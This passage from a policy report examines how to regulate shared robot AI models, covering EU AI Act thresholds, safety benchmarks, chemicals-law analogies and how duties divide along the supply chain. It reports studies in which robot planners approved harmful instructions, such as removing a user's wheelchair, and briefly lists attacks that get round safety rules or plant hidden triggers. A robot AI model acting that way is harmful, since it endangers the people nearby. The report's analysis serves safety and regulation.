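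The answer could change if the backbone developer kept its computation figures secret. When a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into the original model, and that model has no systemic risk, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²². The robot training in the example comes to 90% of that. With 12% more data, the robot developer would become a provider, although neither the robot nor the backbone had changed. If a backbone developer rules out use of its model in the EU, a robot company that sells a system containing the model there anyway also becomes the model's provider, even if it trained nothing.

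A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has duties only for the modification. A robot developer would have to describe its changes and its new training data, which is the information a hospital-robot manufacturer most needs. A lower threshold for models that gain control of a machine would therefore add fairly little to developers' work.

### Measuring capability directly

A regulator could avoid some of these oddities by testing what a model can do. One obvious measure is breadth, meaning how many tasks and robot bodies the model can handle. A tester might choose 50 tasks and run 30 attempts at each, which would take 125 hours at five minutes an attempt. Most developers could afford that. Deciding what counts as one task is harder, since folding a shirt and folding a towel could be one skill or two.

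The result would also depend heavily on how much help the tester gave the model. Five demonstrations per task more than doubled GR00T 2's success rate on unfamiliar work, so a test without demonstrations would understate what any buyer could get the model to do in an afternoon. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a better standard, based on what someone with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. For the hospital fleet, the test could measure what one technician with one robot could get working in a day.

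Another possible measure is how long the robot works without help. The research organisation METR does something similar for software by finding the length of task an AI system completes half the time. If each step of a physical job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a robot has an even chance of completing n = ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is fewer than two steps at S1's 66% per step, between six and seven at 90%, and 69 at 99%.

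Basing tiers on the length of unsupervised work is awkward because the more reliable model gets the stricter rules. This makes some sense, since people leave a reliable robot alone and nobody is beside the emergency stop when it does something dangerous. But a robot that constantly needs help always has somebody within reach of its arm, who could be hurt. The length of unsupervised work is a better guide to what protection a robot needs than to how dangerous its model is.

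*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, suggests a rougher scale. It arranges systems in layers, starting with devices that only sense, such as a face-recognition door lock, followed by museum guides that talk, vehicles that plan routes, robots that handle objects and, finally, robots with memory and tools. Each layer gives an attacker more targets, and errors in an inner layer can spread outwards. A regulator could place a system on this scale in minutes, but a toy arm and a humanoid would fall in the same layer because both handle objects.

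### Tests of whether a robot refuses dangerous instructions

The best-known tests of a robot model's judgement are the ASIMOV benchmarks from Google DeepMind. In the first version, from March 2025, a model must judge whether an action would be acceptable in a scene given as an image or text. The researchers generated many of the scenes by altering real images, and based others on reports of injuries that sent people to hospital. They also tried giving models a "constitution", a written set of rules for robots. With the best automatically generated constitution, a model's answers matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

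That leaves about one answer in six wrong. If each of the example's 20,000 home robots met one comparable case a year, they would misjudge about 3,100 cases a year. The benchmark concentrates on doubtful cases, which may come up less than once a year in an ordinary home. An agreement rate also combines wrongful refusals with wrongful compliance, and refusing to hand someone a kitchen knife for chopping onions is much less serious than handing one to a toddler. A regulator would need a separate figure for each kind of error.

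Google DeepMind released a second version in September 2025, with video and new types of question. It reported that its own Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did best and that letting the model reason before answering improved its safety judgements. Gemini Robotics-ER plans and answers questions, while a separate VLA moves the robot. A high score therefore shows that the planner can recognise a hazard, but the VLA could still spill the boiling water.

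Other tests of planners have had worse results:

- SafeAgentBench, first published in December 2024, gives language-model planners 750 household tasks in a simulator, many of them hazardous. The most cautious system refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail.
- IS-Bench, from June 2025, has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards, and checks whether the planner takes precautions at the right moment. Prompting models to think about safety helped, but they then often failed to finish the task.
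- Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University tested language models as controllers for robots that help people, in a study published in 2025. Every model failed, and several approved taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane, away from its user.

The last result matters most for the hospital fleet, because a robot could carry out that instruction gently and without colliding with anything, so a force limit would not prevent it.

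Evaluations of VLAs themselves mostly measure collisions and reliability. In the March 2025 SafeVLA study, researchers at Peking University trained a model to avoid unsafe actions in simulated homes. The model's total penalty for safety violations was 84% lower than with the best earlier method, and it completed tasks at least as often. This is good evidence that training can make a VLA safer, but only against hazards the simulator could represent.

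LIBERO-Plus, from October 2025, tests how well VLAs perform under changes to a standard set of simulated tasks. Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the wording of the instruction had little effect, because the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether and do what the scene usually called for.

A model that ignores its instructions cannot refuse a dangerous one. Even a VLA that responds to its instructions can refuse only by standing still if it outputs only movements, and an observer could not easily distinguish that from a failure. Developers therefore usually put refusals in a separate planner or filter, which anyone who downloads open weights can leave out. A refusal score measures the complete system, so it is a poor basis for assigning the VLA's weights to a tier.

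These tests also mostly leave out deliberate attacks, so a model could score well on ordinary requests and still fail badly against an attacker. Li and colleagues review attacks on every stage from perception to movement, including altered objects in front of the camera, prompts that get round safety rules, and hidden triggers planted in training data.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, so the scores are weak evidence about the robots on sale in late 2026. They are stronger evidence that the tests vary too much in what they measure for a regulator to pick one number as a threshold yet.

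### Capability depends on the body as well

Suppose the example model runs in a 60 kg humanoid that walks at 1.5 metres a second and in a 1 kg toy arm that moves at 0.25 metres a second. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so the humanoid has 67.5 joules and the arm about 0.03. The humanoid could therefore deliver over 2,000 times as much energy in a collision, but a regulator couldn't learn this from the model's weights. Energy is also an incomplete measure of danger, because the toy arm could injure someone if it held a scalpel.

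Goemans and colleagues use "embodiment gain" to mean the increase in capability that comes from connecting a model to sensors and motors. The same weakness that makes a chatbot mislead someone with an invented fact can make a robot reach for an object that isn't there. Goemans and colleagues argue that tests before release become less informative as more of a system's capability comes from outside the model, whether from bodies, tools, extra computation at run time or restricted data. For robots, they recommend that model developers work with hardware manufacturers to adapt the tests.

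Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops robot models and would benefit if more responsibility moved to the firms that use them. But the energy calculation supports their argument regardless of who makes it. They accept the objection that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it, and they want to keep model-level rules and add others.

Testing the model alone is still the quickest way to find a fault that many robots share. Suppose the example model misses a glass door in one scene out of 10,000. A tester who ran it on 30,000 different recorded scenes with glass doors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one miss. The test would take about an hour at an eighth of a second per scene, the speed of the fast version of GR00T 2, and the finding would apply to all 22,300 machines.

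Li and colleagues give another reason to test shared parts. Many systems use the same few image encoders, and a weakness in one can affect every model built on it. Developers who have never dealt with each other could therefore learn of a weakness from a single test of the encoder they share.

Recorded scenes, however, do not change when the robot moves, so they reveal perception errors and bad first movements but not mistakes that build up over several seconds. They also reveal a problem with glass doors only if the tester thinks to include them. And a tester who knows that the model misses one door in 10,000 still cannot tell whether anybody will get hurt, because that depends on whether the robot is the humanoid or the toy.

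A tier based only on the model will therefore be too strict for the toy or too lenient for the humanoid. Basing it on the strongest body the model can control would protect people near the humanoid, but the toy maker would pay for tests of a danger its product can't cause. The developer might respond by offering a "toy edition" with the same weights and a licence that forbids larger robots, but the tier would then depend on declared purpose again.

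### Rules triggered by the size of the developer

Some proposals regulate the company instead of measuring the model, an approach Goemans and colleagues call "entity governance". It can require a company to have a safety team, channels for reporting problems and a clear process for deciding what to release. Stricter versions would make some developers register or obtain a licence. California's SB 53 already uses both company and model triggers. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

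Company size is easy to check and does not change when someone writes a new prompt or updates the weights. Rules for the company also cover all its models, so a developer could not escape them by splitting one model into several smaller ones. If the developer in the example had to employ incident investigators, they could compare reports from homes and factories.

For robots, though, a company's size is a poor guide to danger. A revenue trigger would miss Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue as of October 2026, though a trigger based on research spending might cover it. Google and NVIDIA would meet almost any threshold, even for a model that only moves toys. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing may favour established companies, that internal procedures can become a formality, and that rules aimed at companies work badly for open-weight models, because many firms share responsibility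 for them.

The number of robots running a developer's weights would be a more relevant measure of size, because it determines how many people one bad update can reach. The AI Act has a loose precedent. When the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic risk, it presumes a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The 20,000 home robots in the example belong mostly to families, so they would not trigger that presumption, but a rule for robots could count machines instead of businesses.

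Developers could count the robots running their model from their own logs or from robot manufacturers' sales figures, but not if the model's weights are open. A threshold based on fleet size would also exempt a small firm with ten patient lifts, any of which could drop somebody. Fleet size is therefore a reasonable basis for requiring a developer to collect incident reports and release updates gradually, but not for deciding which robots need testing before sale.

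## Combining use tiers and capability tiers

Testing the shared model can reveal a fault that every fleet shares, and inspecting a robot where it works can show whom the fault might hurt. A hybrid scheme places some duties on the model and others on each use, with the aim of getting both kinds of knowledge. Examples are the AI Act, EU chemicals law and a scheme engineers use for car parts. Another design, which would place a basic duty on every robot model above some level of capability, is so far only a proposal.

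### The AI Act's two tracks

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set duties according to how an AI system would be used. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, and legislators then had to decide who should be responsible for a model with thousands of uses.

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, wanted to stay close to regulating uses. Its 2022 text would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and the Commission would settle the details later. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith, according to a copy that Bitkom (2022), a German digital-industry association, marked up with its own changes. A draft from the Council of the EU (2022) also required "all necessary and proportionate measures" against further misuse. For a robot,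 a sentence in the manual could have determined whether strict duties or almost none applied.

The European Parliament wanted duties on the models themselves. *Byte by byte* (2023), a history of the dispute by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces how the Parliament's position changed. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". By June the Parliament had settled on separate duties for "foundation models". Providers would have to show the authorities the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even if nobody used their models for anything on the high-risk list.

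In an October 2023 position paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued for regulating uses because safety depends on the application. It said that training computation, user numbers and quantity of data are poor guides to risk. Two models could take the same computation to train even if one was tested carefully and the other hardly at all. If legislators insisted on a tier for models, Google wanted them to base it on performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

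The comparison with crash tests suits robots, but it is an argument against testing models alone. A crash test uses a finished car at a set speed with dummies in the seats. The robot equivalent would be to run the model in a particular body beside a dummy, and the result would be valid only for that body.

Talks on the EU's AI Act broke down on 10 November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in applications rather than in the technology, and opposed a two-tier approach for foundation models. Under their proposal, each developer would instead publish a model card with details such as the number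 of parameters, the intended use, known limits and the results of bias and security tests. Developers would face no sanctions at first.

Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) accused the three governments of endangering the Act by "bowing to the tech industry's claims". Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. That is good evidence of unequal access, but it is irrelevant to whether the argument for regulating uses was right. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators reached a deal in December.

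Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, calls the result a hybrid and describes how its parts connect. The provider documents the model and passes information about it to firms that build on it. A firm that builds a high-risk system uses this information in its own risk assessment and writes instructions for use. A professional user must follow those instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if it poses a risk.

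Most of this chain is missing in the example because only the 200 hospital robots could be high-risk, provided the factory arms have conventional safety systems and don't rate workers. For the other 22,100 machines, the Act requires little more than the backbone's documents. These resemble the model card that the three governments proposed, though the Commission can now fine a provider that fails to supply them. Information also passes mostly down the chain, so the developer might never learn of an accident in a kitchen.

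Industry's complaint about double regulation has continued since the dispute ended. In a November 2023 letter, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) warned of conflicts and overlaps with product-safety law, and legislators accepted much the same argument when they moved machinery in 2026. Two sets of rules waste effort if they require the same evidence twice, but not if the developer tests whether the model misses glass doors and the integrator tests whether the arm stops. Requiring the developer to test the model could even save work. The glass-door test takes about an hour, and every robot manufacturer would otherwise have to run its own, on a model it understands less well than the developer does.

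### Approval under stated conditions

Chip makers have a similar problem with cars. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, normally starts from a complete vehicle function such as braking. Engineers work out how that function could hurt someone, then derive requirements for each part. But a component maker often doesn't know how a vehicle will use its part or what other components will surround it, as Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* explains.

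The standard therefore allows a "safety element out of context", a part that its supplier develops against assumptions about the vehicle. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) describes the supplier's side of this process. With the buyer's side added, the steps are:

1. The supplier writes down and justifies an assumption for each thing it does not know, such as how quickly the part must respond.
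2. It derives safety requirements from those assumptions, and designs and tests the part to meet them.
3. It hands over the assumptions with the part.
4. The buyer compares each assumption with the real vehicle. If one is false, the buyer has to change the vehicle or get new evidence about the part.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, puts this kind of information in a "safety manual". The maker of a part knows how it fails, while the integrator knows the rest of the machine, the site and the maintenance arrangements. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from an industry group, stresses that neither usually has the other's knowledge. A part with a certificate but no manual does not comply, because the standard requires a manual but not a certificate.

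The same guidance points out that nobody can class a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. This also applies to a VLA, since a loss of commands that is harmless in a factory arm may leave a patient hanging in a hoist.

Medical-device makers already have procedures for software of unknown provenance (SOUP), meaning bought-in code that wasn't developed for a medical device. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) proposes treating other firms' machine-learning models the same way, and lists data that the model's developer should give the device manufacturer so that the manufacturer can evaluate safety itself. The maker of the hospital robots in the example could use this approach without waiting for a new law.

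A developer should not be able to satisfy such a scheme by stating that its model has no safety role. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies from automated driving to show how flaws in perception can cause dangerous behaviour even in components that engineers class as not safety-relevant. The developer therefore needs to describe how the model fails, even if another system is meant to protect people.

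Chips are easier to handle than VLAs in that a buyer can measure the temperature and voltage that a chip maker assumed. The most important condition for a VLA is that the scenes it encounters resemble its training data, and a buyer has no instrument to measure that. A useful statement has to replace this condition with cruder ones that a buyer can check.

### A statement for the example model

The table is a draft for the example model, with invented values. It follows the 61508 Association's 22-item checklist for safety manuals, except for several items that don't make sense for a weight file, such as hardware fault tolerance.

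| Subject | Condition | How a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One named weight file, with no fine-tuning or compression | Compare the file's fingerprint |
| Bodies | Fixed arms that carry up to 10 kg, and humanoids that weigh up to 70 kg | Read the robot's data sheet |
| Speed | The hand moves at no more than 1 metre a second, or 0.25 with anyone within 2 metres. A separate controller enforces both limits. | Send full-speed commands and measure the result |
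| Stopping | A system independent of the model stops the robot within 0.5 seconds, without a fall or a dropped load | Trigger a stop in the middle of a task |
| People nearby | Trained adults only | See who can enter the area |
| Excluded uses | Lifting people, using blades or hot liquids near people, and weapons | Inspect the tools and the log of prompts |
| Known failure | The model misses a glass door in about 1 scene in 10,000 | Fit a sensor that detects glass and test it |
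| Reports | The developer's address for accidents and unexpected commands | Send a test report |

The conditions depend on each other, so the 2-metre figure is useless to a buyer who has not met the stopping condition. Suppose somebody walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the hand moves towards them at 1 metre a second. In the half-second before the arm stops, the gap closes by 1.3 metres, leaving 0.7 of the original 2. If the buyer left out the separate stop and relied on the model to notice the person, the model might take 1.25 seconds to react, as π0.7 can on the UR5e. In that time the person and the hand would cover 3.25 metres between them, which is more than the 2-metre gap, so the arm would hit the person before the model reacted.

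Of the four fleets, only the factory arms can meet every condition. Homes have children and untrained visitors, the hospital robots lift people, and the army's supply vehicles are neither arms nor humanoids. Those three fleets make up 91% of the machines, so the developer would have to produce evidence for more uses or tell the manufacturers that they must assess the model themselves.

A developer might prefer to keep the conditions narrow and leave its customers with the risk. Its sales records would make this fairly easy to expose, since a developer that excludes homes cannot plausibly explain supplying weights for 20,000 domestic humanoids. A regulator could disregard a condition that most customers break.

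The statement could also include failure rates. *CUBICS* (2026), a method from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, divides a component's working conditions into situations instead of using one failure rate for every setting. It gives each situation its own assumptions and probabilistic guarantee, and updates them with field data. The overall risk then depends on how often each situation occurs. In simplified form, the overall failure rate is λ = Σ pᵢλᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of time in situation i and λᵢ is the failure rate there.

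Suppose the example model issues 1 dangerous command per million hours in tidy surroundings and 20 in cluttered ones. A factory that is cluttered 5% of the time would have about 2 per million hours, and a home that is cluttered 60% of the time would have about 12. This is a better way to use factory evidence for homes than applying the factory's average directly. But somebody has to define clutter in terms a robot can record. The method also can't supply a rate for a situation that never occurs in factories, such as a toddler holding on to the robot's leg.

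### Exposure scenarios in chemicals law

A single statement fits one kind of use, but EU chemicals law can require suppliers to write many. Under REACH, the main EU chemicals regulation, a firm that registers more than 10 tonnes a year of a substance with certain hazards must assess how people and the environment will be exposed to it. According to ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, the firm writes an exposure scenario for each use it has identified. The scenario describes the working conditions and protective measures that keep exposure under control, and the supplier sends it to customers with the safety data sheet.

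A business that buys the substance must then apply those measures or take an alternative route, such as writing its own safety report, as ECHA (2019) explains in a leaflet for such buyers. A supplier can also restrict who gets the product. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, gives the example of supplying industrial sites but not the general public. Buyers must also tell the supplier if the recommended measures are inappropriate.

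REACH is a hybrid because the duty to assess depends on the substance and its quantity, while the protective measures depend on the use. Under similar rules for robots, the developer in the example would write separate scenarios for an arm behind a fence, a humanoid in a family kitchen and a robot that lifts patients. Each manufacturer would receive the scenario for its robot, add its own tests and pass instructions to the hospital or factory.

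ECHA's *REF-5 Project Report* (2018) covers 898 inspections in 29 countries that checked how well the chemicals version works. Only 18% of the companies had broken a rule, and most suppliers were sending out scenarios as the law requires, but the inspectors did not check the quality of the information. ECHA staff who looked at some of the underlying safety reports found missing scenarios, unclear protective measures and questionable exposure estimates. Inspectors also complained about generic wording and conditions that a buyer could not verify, such as a ventilation system's efficiency given as a percentage reduction in exposure.

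The findings on buyers are more worrying for anyone who wants to copy the scheme:

- Of 519 companies that used the chemicals, 24% had not received a scenario, and nearly all of those had not asked why.
- Among suppliers in the middle of the chain, 43% knew of a use that their own supplier had not covered. Most of them did not report it.
- About 36 companies were using a substance outside the stated conditions. Only one had written its own safety report for that reason.

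The inspected companies were not a representative sample, and the inspections took place in 2017. A later check of more than 2,500 safety data sheets found 35% non-compliant, though Textination's *ECHA* (2024) reports that compliance had improved since earlier projects. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show a trend. ECHA's report recommended that the Commission consider a binding format for scenarios. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the Commission dropped its planned full revision of REACH in April 2026, which makes a broad legislative fix less likely.

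This is the best available evidence for the objection that nobody will read the assumptions. The problem could be worse for robots because their supply chains can be longer. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) already described difficulties in dividing safety work between a chip maker, a parts supplier and a car manufacturer. A shared robot model adds a backbone developer and perhaps a fine-tuner, and the integrator at the end may never see an assumption the backbone developer made.

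Unlike a drum of solvent, a robot can run software that checks some of the conditions. The software could prevent the robot from starting if the model's fingerprint, the body or the speed settings did not match the statement, so the buyer would find out about a mismatch without reading anything. A person would still have to check that only trained adults were nearby, because software could not reliably confirm this, especially if it relied on the same model to recognise them.

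Households are a separate problem because REACH gives consumers none of the duties it gives professional buyers, and handing a family a list of assumptions about its robot would make little sense. The statement should go no further than the manufacturer of the home humanoid, which has to build the conditions into the machine.

### A basic duty on the model, with more duties for some uses

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) proposed a separate "general-risk" category for general-purpose AI while the AI Act was still under negotiation. They argued that treating every such system as high-risk because somebody might put it to a high-risk use would risk over-regulation, so the category should have obligations suited to it. A version for robots would place a modest duty on every model above a capability threshold and add duties for particular uses.

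The line could be low. One workable version would cover any model that its developer releases for at least two kinds of robot, if at least one of them is strong enough to injure somebody. Training computation would not matter, and neither would the form of the output, so a model that produces only movements would qualify. The basic duty might require the developer to:

- keep a record of each version, including its fingerprint and parent model
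- run a standard set of tests on recorded scenes and on at least one robot
- publish a statement of conditions like the one for the example model
- collect incident reports and warn every customer it can identify

Each use would add its own duties. A factory arm would need an independent stop, a home humanoid would need contact limits safe for children, and a patient lift would need an outside assessment. This handles toys better than a pure capability tier does. The developer would test the model once because it can also drive a humanoid, but a toy's manufacturer would have no extra duties because the toy can barely hurt anyone.

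The obvious objection is cost. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 150 European companies signed an open letter in 2023 warning of "disproportionate compliance costs" for developers of foundation models. A rough estimate helps show when this would be true for robots. At $50 an hour, the 125-hour test of 50 tasks would cost $6,250, or $75,000 a year if repeated for monthly updates. One employee to handle incident reports would add $150,000, for a total of $225,000 a year.

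| | Example developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Robots running the model | 22,300 | 100 |
| Full duty, per robot per year | About $10 | $2,250 |
| Full test twice a year, no dedicated employee | Less than $1 | $125 |

The full duty would be trivial for the example's developer but heavy for a start-up. Based on the last row, a regulator could ease the burden on start-ups by requiring a dedicated incident team only above a certain fleet size, and a full test from every developer but only for major versions. These figures leave out lawyers and paperwork, which may well cost more than the tests.

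Open-weight models are harder to fit into this scheme, because their developer has no contract with the firms that download them and no list of customers to warn. Teichmann attributes the AI Act's lighter treatment of such models to the developer's loss of control, which shifts responsibility towards whoever deploys the weights once they are public. A robot manufacturer should therefore have to obtain a statement that matches its weight file, or write one itself, before selling the machine. Medical manufacturers already follow this principle when they use code whose author has no obligations to them.

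A public register of known faults, listed by fingerprint, would help with warnings. Any manufacturer could look up its weight file, even if the developer did not know the manufacturer existed. A manufacturer using a fine-tuned copy would also need to look up the parent model. None of this would reach a hobbyist who installs downloaded weights in a second-hand robot arm, but neither would a use-based scheme.

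### The example's four fleets under each scheme

The first table shows the main duties in each setting. The factory arms have conventional safety systems and do not rate workers, the home humanoids count as household appliances, and the military vehicles are unarmed. The capability scheme is assumed to have the same low threshold as the basic duty.

| Scheme | Homes | Factories | Hospitals | Army |
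|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only | Manufacturer assesses the robot | Manufacturer or integrator assesses the robot | Outside assessment for higher-class medical devices | No civil duty |
| Capability only | Developer tests the model | Same test | Same test | Same test |
| AI Act's two tracks | Use duties, plus the backbone's documents | Same as homes | Use duties, plus the backbone's documents | Backbone's documents only |
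| Stated conditions | Outside the draft statement, so a new assessment | Integrator checks each condition | Excluded, so a new assessment | Outside the draft statement |
| Exposure scenarios | Manufacturer builds in the home scenario | Integrator applies the factory scenario | Hospital applies its scenario | A scenario only if the developer identifies this use |
| Basic duty plus use duties | Basic duty and child-safe contact limits | Basic duty and an independent stop | Basic duty and an outside assessment | Basic duty only |

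The second table compares the schemes on five tests.

| Scheme | Catches a shared fault | Survives a change of use | Reaches military supply | Keeps burden in proportion | An outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only | Rarely | Only if somebody reclassifies the robot | No | Mostly | The robot, yes. Its real purpose, less easily. |
| Capability only | Often | Yes | Yes, through the shared model | No | Yes, with access to the model |
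| AI Act's two tracks | Rarely below the systemic-risk tier | Partly | Documents only | Mostly | Partly |
| Stated conditions | Known faults only | Yes, if somebody rechecks the conditions | Only by contract | Yes | Mostly |
| Exposure scenarios | Only if buyers report back | Poorly, on the record so far | Only if the developer includes it | Yes | The documents, yes. Their use, less easily. |
| Basic duty plus use duties | Often | The basic duty does | The basic duty does | Yes, if it is lighter for small fleets | Mostly |

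Suppose a hospital robot walks into a glass door. Under use-based rules alone, the factories might get no warning. Under the stated-conditions scheme, the hospital's supplier could read about the fault in the model's statement if the developer already knew about it. Only the two schemes that require testing the model give anyone a reason to look for the fault in advance. The basic duty also requires the developer to pass on the hospital's report.

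The army is only a partial exception. The developer may need the army's consent to install new weights in the supply vehicles, but it can still send a warning. A basic duty would require that warning without regulating what the army does next, because the duty applies to a civil company and its shared model. A model trained only for the army would probably stay outside the scheme.

A change of use is harder to handle for every scheme that depends on the setting. If a family asks its humanoid to help a grandmother out of the bath, the model's tests and incident reports still apply, but nobody will carry out the hospital assessment. The manufacturer could block such requests, although any filter that does this has technical difficulties, or it could assume that someone will eventually make one and design the robot accordingly.

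On these tests, the basic duty with extra duties by use is the most promising design, provided it includes the statement of conditions. But the comparison unfairly favours it, because inspectors have spent years finding out how exposure scenarios fail, whereas nobody has tried to run a basic duty for robot models. If developers' statements turned out as vague as many exposure scenarios, the scheme would catch far fewer faults than the table indicates. A regulator could test this by asking a few integrators to check a draft statement against their own robots before making statements compulsory.

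## Dividing duties among developer, manufacturer and operator

Under any regulatory scheme, someone has to test the model, fit the emergency stop and pass on accident reports. If several firms share one of these jobs and none leads it, each may assume that another is doing it. The law may also assign a job to a firm that lacks the information or money to do it.

Three questions help to place each duty:

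1. Who can see the risk, with information that it has or could easily get?
2. Who can reduce the risk most cheaply, counting all the firms that would otherwise do the same work?
3. Whom could an injured person or an authority find and make pay?

If the same party is best placed to see a risk and to reduce it, that party should have the duty. Often, though, one firm sees the risk and another can reduce it more cheaply. The first should then have to share what it knows, and the second should act. If the best-placed firm has gone bankrupt or released its model's weights anonymously, the duty should move to the nearest firm that a court can reach. That will usually be the robot manufacturer, because its name is on the machine.

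Teichmann uses similar principles (control, foreseeability, benefit and capability) to allocate duties under the AI Act. Benefit is the least useful of these for robots, because every firm in the chain profits from the sale.

Which party can fix a problem most cheaply can depend on how many robots have it. Suppose retraining the example model to recognise glass doors would cost $300,000, while a sensor that detects glass costs $100 per robot. If only the 200 hospital robots ever encounter glass doors, sensors would cost $20,000 in total, so the manufacturer should fit them. If all 22,300 machines do, sensors would cost $2.2 million, so the developer should retrain the model. The two options cost the same at 3,000 robots.

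### Who should lead each duty

Whoever collected the data is mainly responsible for its quality. The developer can count how many of its recordings show wheelchairs, but a manufacturer that receives only the finished weights can't. Likewise, a fine-tuner is responsible for the data it adds, and the backbone developer for its images and text. Responsibility for testing the model is divided in much the same way, but the manufacturer also has to test it in the robot, because the developer's tests can't show how hard a particular arm hits.

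The manufacturer is responsible for the physical safety system, or the integrator is when the guards depend on the site. The developer should describe how the model fails, so that the engineer designing the stop knows which failures it must handle. The integrator should assess the site before the robot starts work. The deployer should then take over that duty, since only the deployer will know about later changes to the site, such as a workbench moved within the arm's reach.

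Logging a robot's commands takes little storage. An arm that carries out 50 commands a second, each with 14 four-byte numbers, produces about 10 megabytes an hour, or 40 gigabytes in a factory year. Investigators also need the camera images to replay a bad command, but the robot could save only those from the half-minute before each stop or collision.

| Duty | Model developer | Fine-tuner | Manufacturer or integrator | Deployer |
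|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Leads for the original data | Leads for added data | Reports gaps that its tests reveal | Reports unusual conditions on site |
| Model testing | Leads | Repeats the tests on its copy | Tests the model in the robot | No duty |
| Physical safety system | Describes how the model fails | Describes new failures | Leads | Keeps guards and sensors working |
| Site assessment | States the conditions it tested | States any changes to them | Leads before start-up | Leads after start-up |
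| Training of users | Explains the model's limits | Explains new limits | Writes the instructions | Leads |
| Logging | Records every release | Records the parent model | Leads by building the recorder | Keeps the logs |
| Updates | Leads on correcting the weights | Corrects its own copy | Approves each update for its robot | Picks a safe time to install |
| Incident reports | Compares reports and warns all customers | Passes reports to the developer | Leads on telling authorities and the developer | Tells the manufacturer |

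In homes, the manufacturer should take over most of the operator's duties. A family can't train every child who visits, so the humanoid has to be safe around people with no training.

### What Article 25 requires

The AI Act has its own rule for moving duties along the chain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page carries the text as amended in July 2026. A distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

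- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose a manufacturer sells a robot for moving linen, and another firm resells it as a rehabilitation device that needs an outside assessment. The reseller replaces the manufacturer as the provider of that specific system, but the manufacturer still has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. For the example model, the manufacturer would have to disclose that the robot misses about one glass door in 10,000. It would probably also have to let the reseller run its own test scenes, though not necessarily hand over the weights.

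The manufacturer can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that never wanted its linen robot near patients has a fair reason to opt out, since it should not have to pay for someone else's medical project. But the reseller still becomes the provider and must meet all of the duties with less information. A better rule would let the manufacturer refuse testing access but require it to disclose known dangers, because sending a list of failures takes almost no effort.

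A developer that sells only weights has not supplied a complete AI system, so the more relevant rule is Article 25(4). It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and other help the provider needs. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union adds "AI model" to the list of supplies and allows fines for breaches. Article 25(4) has no opt-out like the linen-robot manufacturer's, so a developer can avoid the duty only by not supplying providers of high-risk systems.

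Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written-agreement requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It is unclear whether a vision-language-action model that outputs only movements is general-purpose. If it is, its developer must have a written agreement with every provider that uses it in a high-risk system, including firms that downloaded the weights without telling the developer. Standard terms attached to the download might satisfy the rule, but they would not help the developer identify those firms.

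*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes similar difficulties with other suppliers. A robot maker may reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. The provider of an online service that a system calls while running may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. The Act does not define how much information is enough, and Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may stop selling to high-risk customers. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) published the paper in a series supported by members including Apple and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but the missing contracts are still a real problem.

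Fine-tuning leaves another gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must document a modification too small to create a new provider. The law firm thinks this silence suggests that the original provider remains responsible. If so, the backbone developer in the example would have to document robot data it may never have seen, because the robot training falls well below the one-third compute threshold.

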